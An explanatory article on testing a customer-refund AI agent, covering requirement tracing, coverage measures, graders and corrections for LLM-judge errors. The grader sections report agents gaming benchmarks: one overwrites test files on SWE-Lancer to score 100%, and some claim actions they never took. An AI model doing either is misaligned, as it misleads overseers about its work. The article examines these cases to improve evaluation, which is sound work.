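A reviewer who traces requirements to tests finds that R3 has no test, and tracing in the other direction shows that T8 has no requirement. T8 passes when the agent gives an unhappy customer a voucher, which someone at the vendor evidently thinks it should do. The shop must either add a requirement about vouchers or have the behaviour removed. Aviation reviewers treat code the same way. Zietsman notes that code with no requirement behind it is a certification finding even if it works correctly.

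The other columns matter too, because the March pass for R2 may not hold for the May agent if the vendor changed the model in between. The grader for R2 also reads only the closing email, not the payments database (a later section covers faulty graders).

A link can also be too broad to be useful. For Aravantinos and Diehl's obstacle-recognising network, engineers could link every city picture to the one requirement about cities, but that wouldn't justify choosing any particular picture. Likewise, a vendor could link 300 conversations to R2 even if all 300 were about broken kettles. The reviewer needs to see which situation each scenario represents, such as a late return, a gift, or an order from which the customer keeps one item.

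### How a full table can mislead

The vendor could fill the gaps in an afternoon by deleting T8 and adding T9, in which a customer politely asks for a neighbour's address and the agent declines. Every requirement would then have a passing test and every test would have a requirement, so the vendor could claim 100% requirements coverage.

That claim would count R3 as covered after one easy run, even though the requirement concerns failures that may happen once in a thousand conversations. It would also count R4, but T7 doesn't really test R4, because an agent can be very unfair and still reply courteously to one angry customer. Vague requirements are the easiest to "cover" because almost any pleasant conversation can serve as a test. A reviewer should reject a link if nobody can describe a run that would violate the requirement.

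A vendor can also adjust the requirements after seeing the results. Suppose the agent correctly resolves 160 of 200 eligible test requests, or 80%. Thirty of those requests concern gifts, and the agent got only 12 of them right. If the vendor now restricts R2 to customers who paid for the order themselves, the score becomes 148 out of 170, or 87%, and the agent passes. There may be good reasons to have a person handle gift returns. But the vendor chose the restriction because of these results, so it needs fresh runs to show that the agent meets the narrower requirement, and it needs code that hands gift returns to a person. If the vendor dates its requirements and gives a reason for each change, an outsider can spot this kind of adjustment.

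The table can't show that a requirement is missing. For example, R1 to R4 don't specify how soon the refund must arrive or whether the agent may change the address on an account before issuing one, so the table would still be full if the agent did badly on both.

### What developers of agents leave untested

In practice, the requirements with few tests are often those about security, privacy and performance. Software engineers call these non-functional requirements because they concern how well or how safely a system works, rather than which tasks it performs. *Tangent*, a 2026 study of testing practices by Pan, Stennett and colleagues, found that only about 7 to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects address them, as reported by Huo and colleagues (including Pan). Most of those tests concern security, and far fewer cover performance, memory or resilience.

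The percentage is low partly because such tests are hard to build. Huo and colleagues mention that performance tests need realistic workloads, security tests need hostile inputs, and resilience tests need a way to make tools time out or return broken data, which agent frameworks rarely provide. The percentage also counts tests, not requirements, so a project with 1,000 tests might cover its privacy requirement quite well with ten of them. The 7 to 8% figure is therefore a reason to look at the row for R3 first, but it doesn't show how many projects lack such tests.

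Two other studies suggest that the problem is wider. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks and 439 applications. Developers spent over 70% of their testing effort on deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% on the part that the model drives. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. If the shop followed this pattern, it would have many tests for R1 and few for the other requirements.

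Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests rarely target boundary cases, attacks or failures that develop over several tool calls. In 152 of the projects, the agent could do similar things in several ways, so a control on one might not cover another. If the refund agent could also issue store credit, for example, the team would need to decide how R1 applies to credit and test that too. The study covered only what the repositories contained, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards work, and some teams may keep other tests elsewhere.

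### Written specifications and their gaps

The companies that train language models face the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both describe in ordinary language how the models should behave. A shop that rents a model might hope to rely on these documents for requirements it hasn't written itself.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested models against such documents. It turned the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, collected answers from 16 models by six developers, and used language models to judge whether the answers complied. Anthropic's models complied most, with claude-3-7-sonnet averaging 84% on Claude's Constitution. That model is now old, and Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026, so in the trace table's terms both the requirement and the agent version have changed.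 OpenAI released its own evaluations and a dataset for the Model Spec in 2026.

A compliance score of this kind depends on a document that settles what the model should do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for cases that such documents leave unsettled. The study built its scenarios from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, far more than a typical specification covers, and compared the responses of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers found problems in OpenAI's Model Spec through scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly, and they note that even detailed rules can be too coarse to give consistent guidance. Looking for disagreement takes little effort and turns up possible gaps, but it doesn't prove that a gap exists, since two companies may want different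 behaviour.

The shop can test its refund policy the same way, by asking five employees how much to refund a customer who bought three shirts for the price of two and returns one. If they give three different amounts, the policy doesn't settle the question, and "resolved correctly" in R2 has no meaning for that request. Rules may also contradict each other. One line of the agent's instructions might allow loyal customers some leniency on deadlines while another sets the same deadline for everybody, so the agent would violate one of them whatever it did. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) proposes using a language model to search for such conflicts.

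### Can anyone show that a list of requirements is complete?

Zietsman argues that aviation has for decades had a workable way to tell whether requirements are complete, and that the developers of AI agents have ignored it. Under DO-178C, as he describes it, a set of requirements is complete when everything downstream has a requirement that explains it and every requirement has evidence downstream. He accepts that this method does not work for a neural network. But the document that governs the agent, such as its instructions or a company policy, is fixed text. However randomly the agent behaves, people can check whether that document defines success, sets limits, names the evidence that would show compliance and states when it expires.

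He answers two objections. The first is that informal documents have always been incomplete. He replies that aviation's requirements are also written in natural language, and reviewers have still held them to such criteria. The second is that a complete document can't make a random system obey it. He concedes this, and claims only that a document with stated limits gives people a reason to step in when something crosses those limits.

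The proposal is a sensible checklist, but following it does not ensure that the requirements are complete. The shop's tidied table meets the two-way condition for tests, yet it still has no requirement on how soon refunds arrive. In aviation, unexecuted code can expose such an omission, but Zietsman observes that building an agent involves no step that forces a gap to surface. He therefore demands a complete document, but his observation is an equally good reason to doubt that anybody could recognise one by reading it. The shop would learn more by going through its refund policy clause by clause, reading old complaints, and looking in recorded runs for actions that no requirement covers.

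Zietsman's evidence on current practice is mixed. Five language models rated 34 governance documents on seven principles, and 32 of the documents scored below 3.5 out of 7. Zietsman designed the scoring scheme himself and offers no independent check of it. He acknowledges this circularity, and he has no data connecting low scores to failures in use. However, none of the 34 documents stated any condition under which it would stop being valid, and that result doesn't depend much on the scheme.

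That omission is easy to repair by following the model of DO-330, aviation's standard for software tools. If a tool changes, the applicant must analyse the impact and requalify the affected parts. If only the environment it runs in changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. The shop could add a line to R2 stating that its results lapse when the vendor changes the model, the instructions or a tool, or when the shop changes its refund policy, unless the vendor shows that the change doesn't matter.

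### Letting a language model check the links

Keeping a trace table up to date is tedious. With 66 requirements and 34 tests, somebody has to decide for each of 2,244 pairs whether the test covers the requirement. Engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom used a language model for this job. In *LLM-based Coverage Analysis of Tests and Requirements* (2026), Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues gave the model each pair in a separate prompt and compared its answers with a table that people had already validated.

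Over ten repetitions, the accuracy was between 90.6% and 91.4%. Only 178 of the 2,244 pairs were real links, so a program that always answered "not covered" would score 92.1%. The model found 35 to 41% of the real links. Mariotti and colleagues prefer to measure missed links as a share of all pairs, which came to about 5%. That figure is small mainly because real links are rare. A program that found none of them would score only 7.9%.

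A longer prompt with examples raised the share of real links found to about 60%, but the model took roughly four times as long, and about four in five of the links it proposed were wrong. On four other projects, where the study didn't compare prompts, the model found between 57 and 76% of the links. It was more accurate than the "not covered" program on two of them. Some of the model's apparent errors may be real links that the human reviewers overlooked, but the study didn't check for this.

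So a model can shorten the work but still leave some of it undone. With the longer prompt, the model proposed about 500 pairs. A reviewer who read only those pairs would confirm about 107 links and miss about 71.

A test can be linked to the right requirement and still check it poorly. For example, a test labelled R1 that asks for a refund of 150 euros never comes near the limit. In *Leveraging AI for Automated Requirement to Test Alignment in Automotive Embedded Systems*, a master's thesis at Volvo Cars, Sjölander and Svantesson (2026) call this an alignment gap. They built a checker for such gaps that uses a language model to rate each line of a test against the linked requirement. To test the checker, they planted faults in 46 well-matched tests and counted how often the rating of the altered line fell.

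The checker consistently gave low marks to tests unrelated to their requirement, but it often missed smaller faults. It caught at most 63.5% of the cases in which one vehicle signal had been swapped for another, and only 36 to 45% of subtle changes such as a slightly different expected value. These figures may be too high, because its overall verdicts on unchanged tests also varied between runs, so some ratings could have fallen by chance. A wrong expected value could let a test of R1 pass with a limit of 500 euros, so a person still has to read each important test beside its requirement.

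## Choosing what coverage is a percentage of

A trace table shows which requirements have tests, but not how much of the agent's behaviour those tests exercised. To express that as a percentage, the vendor needs a list of things to exercise. For ordinary code the list comes from the source, but an agent has no such list, so the vendor has to choose one. Different lists give very different percentages for the same tests.

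Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report that accompanies an open-source testing tool, proposes five measures. Suppose the refund agent's vendor makes 300 test runs and gets these results:

| Measure | Formula | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool coverage | tools called in at least one run ÷ tools available | 6 ÷ 6 = 100% |
| Boundary coverage | parameter limits that some run came close to ÷ parameter limits listed | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
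| Path coverage | distinct paths observed ÷ estimated number of possible paths | 40 ÷ 58 = 69% |
| State coverage | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states observed and λ the number expected | 1 − e^(−50/50) = 63% |
| Model coverage | language models tested ÷ language models the agent should support | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |

Bhardwaj takes the geometric mean of the five (the fifth root of their product) as an overall score, which here is 74%. He prefers this to an ordinary average because a zero on any measure makes the score zero. But the refund agent uses only one model, so its vendor automatically gets 100% for model coverage. The geometric mean of the other four is 68%. The vendor should publish the measures separately, since the shop can't tell from "74%" that the tests missed half of the parameter limits.

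### Tools and their parameters

Tool coverage takes almost no effort to measure, because a program can count the tools used in recorded runs. A low figure is informative because it reveals gaps in testing. If no run used the tool for changing an address, for example, nobody knows how the agent uses it. A high figure is much less informative, since one trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones, as Bhardwaj acknowledges.

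*One Step at a Time* (2026) uses a version that looks at each run separately:

coverage = expected tools that the agent called ÷ expected tools

A run counts as following the procedure if it calls at least 50% of the expected tools. For an ordinary refund, these might be the order lookup, the policy lookup, the refund tool and the email tool. An agent that looked up the order and paid the refund, without checking the policy or emailing the customer, would pass with two of the four. The formula also ignores the order of the calls, the values in them and any extra tools the agent used. *One Step at a Time* reasonably ignores order because its tasks can be done in several valid orders, and it describes the measure as a proxy that doesn't prove correct execution.

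Boundary coverage takes the values into account. The refund tool might accept any amount from 0.01 to 10,000 euros, so those are its two limits. The limit that matters for R1 is 200 euros, which lies between them and is included only if somebody adds it. Boundary coverage also takes more work, because to test the agent at 200.01 euros, a tester has to write a conversation that leads the model to request that amount. Calling the tool directly with 200.01 euros is easier but tests only the code.

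### Sequences of tool calls

Some of the refund agent's failures, such as confirming a refund by email before trying to pay it, depend on the order of its actions. Path coverage takes order into account. A path is roughly the sequence of tools that the agent calls in a run. The denominator is hard to set because six tools allow 9,330 sequences of up to five calls, and most of these, such as five emails in a row, should never happen. If the surrounding code fixes which step can follow which, a program can list the permitted paths up to a chosen length. The refund agent's model chooses freely, so the vendor has to estimate the total.

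Bhardwaj uses a formula called Chao1, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If many species turn up only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed others. If every species turns up dozens of times, it has probably missed few. For sequences of tool calls, the formula is:

estimated total = sequences seen + (sequences seen once)² ÷ (2 × sequences seen twice)

The vendor's 300 runs produced 40 distinct sequences, of which 12 appeared once and 4 twice. The estimated total is 40 + 144 ÷ 8 = 58, so coverage appears to be 40 ÷ 58, or 69%.

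This percentage tends to overstate the vendor's coverage. *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods to software testing, explains that Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total. There may be far more than 58 sequences, in which case the true coverage is far below 69%. Suppose the agent has 500 further sequences, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a run. The 300 runs would have about an 86% chance of missing all of them. The vendor would still calculate 69%, although the true figure would be at most 7%. Together, those 500 sequences would appear in only one run in 2,000, so the shop might not care about them unless one of them causes a large financial loss.

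Estimated coverage can also fall when the tests find something new. If the 301st run reveals a new sequence, the vendor has seen 41 sequences, 13 of them only once, so the estimated total rises to 62 and coverage falls to 66%. If the 301st run instead repeats one of the sequences seen once, coverage rises to 77%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can fall for a while as runs are added. A vendor that may stop at any time can therefore wait for a favourable run, so it should fix the number of runs in advance.

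Chao1 also does not account for situations outside the tests. If the order lookup works in every test scenario, the sequences the agent uses during an outage are missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

### States

A sequence of tool calls leaves out what the tools returned. For example, two refunds in a row are correct if a customer sent back two items separately, but wrong if the second refund repeats the first. State coverage counts the situations the agent reached during its runs. The number of possible situations is unlimited if every difference in wording counts, so someone has to decide which ones to treat as the same.

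*GraphACM* (2026) measures how consistently an agent acts. It merges equivalent states from repeated runs of one task into a single point on a graph and shows the agent's actions as lines leading away from that point. A tester can then see where runs reached the same state and continued differently.

For the refund agent, a state could record whether the order is eligible, whether the shop has refunded none, part or all of the price, whether a person has approved the refund, and whether the agent has sent an email. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 states, few enough to list. But an order with 20 euros refunded is in the same state as one with 199 euros refunded, so a test of the first counts as covering the second, even though the next payment on the second is likely to hit the limit. A finer division would separate them but require more tests.

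If the vendor has a list of 24 states, coverage is the share of them that the tests reached. Bhardwaj's formula is for agents without a complete list, and its result depends heavily on λ. With 50 states observed, coverage is 86% if λ is 25, 63% if it is 50 and 39% if it is 100. He suggests setting λ from early test runs, but admits that this is circular because the measure of testing then depends on tests. Neuron coverage had a similar problem with its threshold, and *RACC* (2026) describes neuron-level measures as impractical for models as large as language models.

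### Combinations of operating conditions

Paths and states depend on what the agent does, while the tester can set the operating conditions directly. For the refund agent, the vendor might list ten conditions: the customer's language, the customer's tone, the age of the order, the payment method, the kind of item, who placed the order, the amount, earlier refunds, how the order lookup responds and how the email service responds. Suppose each has four values. The order lookup, for instance, might respond normally, respond slowly, return incomplete data or fail.

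Ten conditions with four values each give 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten cents a run, trying each one once would cost about 105,000 euros. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values from different conditions occur together in some scenario. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720. One scenario sets all ten conditions and therefore covers 45 of the 720, so at least 16 scenarios are necessary. A program that chooses them well needs a few dozen.

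The case for testing pairs comes largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a series of NIST studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two parameters caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, gives a maximum of four to six interacting factors across six studies, but calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

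NIST therefore warns that testing all pairs is not enough. For strong assurance, it recommends covering all combinations of four to six values, and reports that in multiple studies such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This takes many more scenarios. The refund agent's ten conditions have 53,760 combinations of four values, and covering them all takes at least 256 scenarios. Covering all combinations of six takes at least 4,096.

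These figures come from conventional software, so they don't establish the same pattern for a language model. In ordinary code, a failure that needs two conditions will normally occur whenever both are present, so one test of that pair is enough. With an agent, the combination of a French-speaking customer and a slow order lookup might raise the failure rate from 1% to 20%. One run would then miss the problem four times out of five. Twenty runs would show at least one failure about 99% of the time, but running each of 30 scenarios 20 times takes 600 runs. A model's failures might also depend on small contributions from many conditions, so that no pair stands out. Pairwise coverage is still a good way to spread scenarios across the operating conditions, but the NIST studies don't show that an agent tested this way has few faults left.

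The list can also omit a condition, such as customers who send photographs. Some combinations are impossible, such as an order lookup that both fails and returns an order from last week. The vendor has to exclude these but should record each exclusion, because each one shrinks the denominator.

Pairwise scenarios aren't a sample of real customer requests either, and they involve outages and angry customers far more often than the requests in the shop's inbox do. The share of scenarios that the agent handles correctly therefore can't replace the success rate in R2, which refers to a random sample of last quarter's requests.

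### Hazards and written instructions

A hazard is a way the agent could cause harm. The refund agent could pay twice, pay the wrong person, reveal an address or promise money that never arrives. Hazard coverage is the share of listed hazards for which the vendor has run at least one scenario that could trigger the harm, so it can reach 100% even if nobody thought to list some hazards. It directs testing towards what the shop fears most, but making the list takes people who know the business, and many of the scenarios need hostile customers or broken tools. The vendor can't simply copy a standard list. Huo and colleagues mention several catalogues of agent failures, but find none that covers tools, memory, security and communication between agents together.

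A vendor can also build a list from instructions that already exist. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes this for software written by language models, with the requirements in the prompt as the denominator. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) apply the idea to skills, reusable documents that tell an agent how to do a kind of job, such as editing spreadsheets. They used a language model to turn 202 skills into rules of the form "When this happens, the agent shall do that", and people corrected the results. One rule requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet.

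This produced 4,283 rules. Tan and colleagues then examined runs by five combinations of agent and model on 87 benchmark tasks. On average, the runs covered only 39 to 46% of the rules, so a benchmark can leave more than half of an agent's written instructions untested. The percentages are approximate because the researchers used a language model to classify which rules each run had covered. Its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 359 cases, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 98%.

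The refund agent's instructions would be an easy list to start from. But if they don't mention gift returns, full coverage of the instructions won't reveal the omission.

### What remains unknown about a covered item

Tan and colleagues count a rule as covered when the situation it describes arises, even if the agent then breaks the rule. This makes sense for a measure of testing, but an agent could break every rule and still have 100% coverage. In their results, the agent Codex with the model GPT-5.5 completed 53% of the tasks and OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33%, but both covered about 44% of the rules.

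A single run, even a successful one, reveals little about how the agent usually behaves on a path. Suppose 120 of the refund agent's 300 runs follow the sequence of order lookup, policy lookup, refund and email, and the agent pays the wrong amount in six of them. The first of the 120 runs covers the path. The other 119 add nothing to coverage, but the vendor needs them to estimate that the agent fails on this path about 5% of the time. The vendor has no useful estimate of the failure rate for the 12 sequences that appeared only once.

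The vendor should therefore report, for each item, how many runs reached it and how many of those failed. Common testing tools don't make this easy. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues examined six open-source frameworks, partly with the help of a language model. Some calculate pass rates over a whole dataset, but none explicitly handles several evaluations of the same input.

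### Why the percentage changes when the tests don't

An agent's coverage can change when the same tests are repeated, whereas an ordinary program's normally stays the same. Suppose the refund agent changes an address in one test run out of 100 on average. A campaign of 100 runs has a 63% chance of including such a run, so a vendor that repeats the campaign will sometimes report 100% tool coverage and sometimes 83%, with the same agent and scenarios. With 300 runs, the chance of reaching all six tools rises to 95%. Two coverage figures are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same number of runs.

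Path coverage varies more easily because there are more paths to miss. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions in ten runs on the same question. In Yagubyan's office tasks, agents averaged 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences in ten runs, depending on the model.

More paths may also be a bad sign. Mehta ran four models on 200 questions, for a total of 8,000 runs. Accuracy was 82 to 87% on questions where the runs took at most two paths, and 41 to 65% where they took four or more. Yagubyan found more distinct sequences for vague requests (2.4) than for scheduling tasks (1.6). So a vendor could increase the number of observed paths by writing vaguer test requests or by shipping a more erratic agent. If the count rises from 40 to 60 sequences after an update, the shop should check what the agent is doing in the new ones.

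Tan and colleagues handle the variation sensibly by running every task three times, calculating coverage separately for each round, and reporting the average and the range.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Bhardwaj claims that if one test suite scores at least as high as another on all five of his measures, it will on average find at least as many distinct faults, "under mild regularity conditions on the fault distribution". He doesn't state these conditions, though the claim depends on them.

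The claim implies that two suites with identical scores find equally many faults on average, since each scores at least as high as the other. But a suite of 30 ordinary returns and a suite of 30 gift returns could use the same tools in the same order, with similar amounts, and reach the same states if the vendor's list of states doesn't mention gifts. If the agent handles ordinary returns well and gift returns badly, only the second suite will reveal the problem. The conditions would have to rule out such cases by assuming that faults are closely tied to the items the measures count, but a certifier would want to know whether that is true.

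The report's appendix of proofs does not prove this claim. Bhardwaj appeals to the link between code coverage and fault detection in conventional software, but Inozemtseva and Holmes found that link to be much weaker among suites of equal size. He also cites his own experiment with 5,250 runs of five models in three settings, but he reports only token counts, cost and response time. To test the claim, he would have needed suites with different coverage and agents with known faults. In a second experiment the pass rate stayed at 100%, so there were no failures for better coverage to find. He writes that experiments with deliberately introduced faults are in preparation.

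*AgentAssay* is also the work of one independent researcher, and some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, it lists the same method's power to detect changes in behaviour as both 0.86 and 0.79. The coverage formulas can still be useful for finding gaps, but a vendor can't cite *AgentAssay* as evidence that a high score means few remaining faults.

### Choosing without an accepted standard

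Huo and colleagues noted in 2026 that no other measure has won general acceptance either. Developers instead test unusual cases, sample recorded runs, group similar requests or set an acceptable number of failures. Huo and colleagues list formal measures of adequacy as an open problem, and expect they will have to include tool use, inputs, memory and effects on the environment, while allowing for random behaviour.

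An aviation certifier can look up which kind of coverage a Level A program needs, but the shop has to judge whether the vendor chose a sensible list. For the refund agent, hazards and pairs of operating conditions suit the main claim best, because the vendor can write both lists before the first run and the shop can add to them. Counts of tools and sequences are more useful for finding gaps, as structural coverage is in aviation. If no run used the address tool, the vendor needs another scenario. If one run out of 300 sent the confirmation email before the refund, somebody should read that run and check whether any requirement forbids it.

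## Checking that the grader measures the requirement

The vendor's trace table links scenario T6 to the right requirement, R2 (at least 85% of eligible refund requests resolved correctly). But the language model that grades T6 reads only the agent's closing email, so a run can pass even if the customer never gets the refund.

The testing literature calls a grader an oracle. Huo and colleagues explain that agents make the choice of oracle harder, because one request can have several acceptable outcomes and a comparison with a single expected answer would fail good runs. The vendor can choose among five kinds of grader:

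| Grader | Example for the refund agent | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the final state | The payments database shows one refund of 39.90 euros on this order, and nothing else has changed | Passes an agent that broke a rule on the way |
| Rule over the trajectory | The confirmation email comes after the refund tool has reported success | Fails an agent that solved the task in an unforeseen way |
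| Human review | An employee reads the run and decides whether a torn seam counts as damage | Two reviewers disagree, or a tired one misses something |
| Language model as judge | A model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent explained a refusal clearly | Passes a confident but wrong reply |
| Metamorphic test | Returning two shirts from an order never brings a smaller refund than returning one of them | Passes an agent that makes the same mistake both times |

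A metamorphic test compares two related runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either. It suits the three-for-two offer on shirts, where the shop's policy doesn't specify how much to refund. If the agent refunds less for two shirts than for one, at least one of the runs is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

Most requirements need a combination of checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. A state check confirms that the refund was processed, a trajectory rule confirms that the agent ran an identity check and refunded at most 100, and a language model rates the agent's empathy and clarity. This division is sensible because it uses the language model only for what code can't decide. For most of R2's requests, a database check could verify the amount and a simple rule could check that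 the email states the same amount.

### Graders that rewarded the wrong thing

In the benchmark τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Some requests are impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these impossible tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

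The shop's tests of late returns could have the same flaw, since the correct outcome there is no payment. The vendor can find such tests by running two dummy agents, one that does nothing and one that refunds everything, and checking which tests they pass.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task really requires the ability it is supposed to test, whether a passing grade means the agent completed the task, and how the benchmark reports its results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed grading in seven and weak reporting in all ten. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. On OSWorld, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Under the checklist, state checks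 should accept every correct final state and also cover parts of the environment that should have stayed the same. The refund agent's check should therefore detect whether the agent also changed the customer's address.

A run can end in the correct final state and still contain violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined τ-bench runs by three models and reports that 27–78% of the successes involved a violation, such as misstating the policy or claiming an action that the agent never took. The share of tasks solved in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24% when runs with violations were excluded. The exact figures deserve some caution because GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, and a single unanswered customer question could disqualify a run. The researchers also analysed 131 cases by hand.

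Graders can also fail good runs, although it isn't always clear what counts as good. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic treats this failure as a limit of the test. But a shop might well prefer an agent that doesn't find loopholes in its refund policy, so the requirement should specify what counts as good before anybody writes the grader.

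### The two audits of SWE-bench

Graders made of ordinary code can also be wrong after experts have checked them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software-repair problems, and an agent solves one if its code passes the problem's tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, from February, in which at least six engineers looked at each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

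OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362.

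Models sometimes passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled an unstated parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. A model can pass such a test because of what it saw in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and classified 200 as broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share may be higher, since these closer reviews covered only flagged tasks.

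The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete solutions probably explain part of this. The engineers named such tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark.

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes every grader, which exposes graders that are too strict. The vendor should add a deliberately wrong solution to expose those that are too lenient. For T6, this could be a run that sends a perfect email but makes no payment.

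### How reliable language models are as judges

A judge's reliability depends heavily on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students, and found that the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had the easier task of deciding whether items from different peer reviews were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones.

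Judges also react to features that should not matter. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve such biases and found severe ones in most judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Newer judges have improved unevenly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) changed the material given to judges and counted how many verdicts stayed the same. When judges were given the original material again, 96 to 99% did. For the median 2026 judge, making an answer longer left 98% of verdicts unchanged in one test and 86% in another. Adding an appeal to authority left 78% unchanged, and changing the emotional tone left only 65%. The refund agent's emails are friendly and may well mention "our finance team", so the tone and authority biases matter more to the shop than the length bias.

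Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so taking a majority vote among several of them helps less than one might expect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations between votes of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries from the Qwen3 model family and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries from the MiniMax family.

A judge can detect a problem without affecting the test result. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, while the automatic check that could block a release flagged none. In a later analysis of 220 conversations, the judge had written 114 notes about problems with order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of these notes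 under "brand voice". The release check didn't use the judge's scores and failed only when the agent crashed or violated a fixed rule. The paper's title therefore makes the judge seem worse than the evidence shows. The study covers one company's agent, but reviewers of other agents can look for missing categories by comparing the scoring form with the wording of the requirement.

### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors

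Suppose the vendor keeps the language model as the grader for R2, and it passes 98% of good runs and 40% of bad ones. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the judge will pass this share of the runs:

0.98 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ) = 0.40 + 0.58 × θ

Even an agent that got every request wrong would score 40%. Solving for θ gives the correction:

true success rate = (observed pass rate − 0.40) ÷ 0.58

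An observed pass rate of 90% therefore means a success rate of (0.90 − 0.40) ÷ 0.58 = 86%. This is above the 85% that R2 requires, but R2 also requires 95% confidence. If the judge passed 180 of 200 runs, the lower confidence bound on the pass rate is 85.1% (the next section explains the calculation), which would be enough if the judge made no errors. The corrected bound is (0.851 − 0.40) ÷ 0.58, or about 78%, so the vendor hasn't shown that the agent meets R2. With this judge, the observed bound would have to reach 89.3%.

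The 98% and 40% are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this. It is based on the following variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × g(1 − g)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀] ÷ (g − b)²

Here p is the observed pass rate over n runs, g is the judge's pass rate on m₁ runs that people labelled good, and b is the judge's pass rate on m₀ runs that they labelled bad. If the vendor estimated g and b from 50 runs each, Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes small-sample adjustments, lowers the bound from 78% to about 76%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from g, because most of the agent's runs are good. For R2, the vendor should therefore label about twice as many good runs as bad ones.

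The correction works only if the judge errs at the same rates on the test runs as on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined how two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the difference g − b for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3, which is hardly better than guessing. Using one model's error rates to correct both scores could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model is worse.

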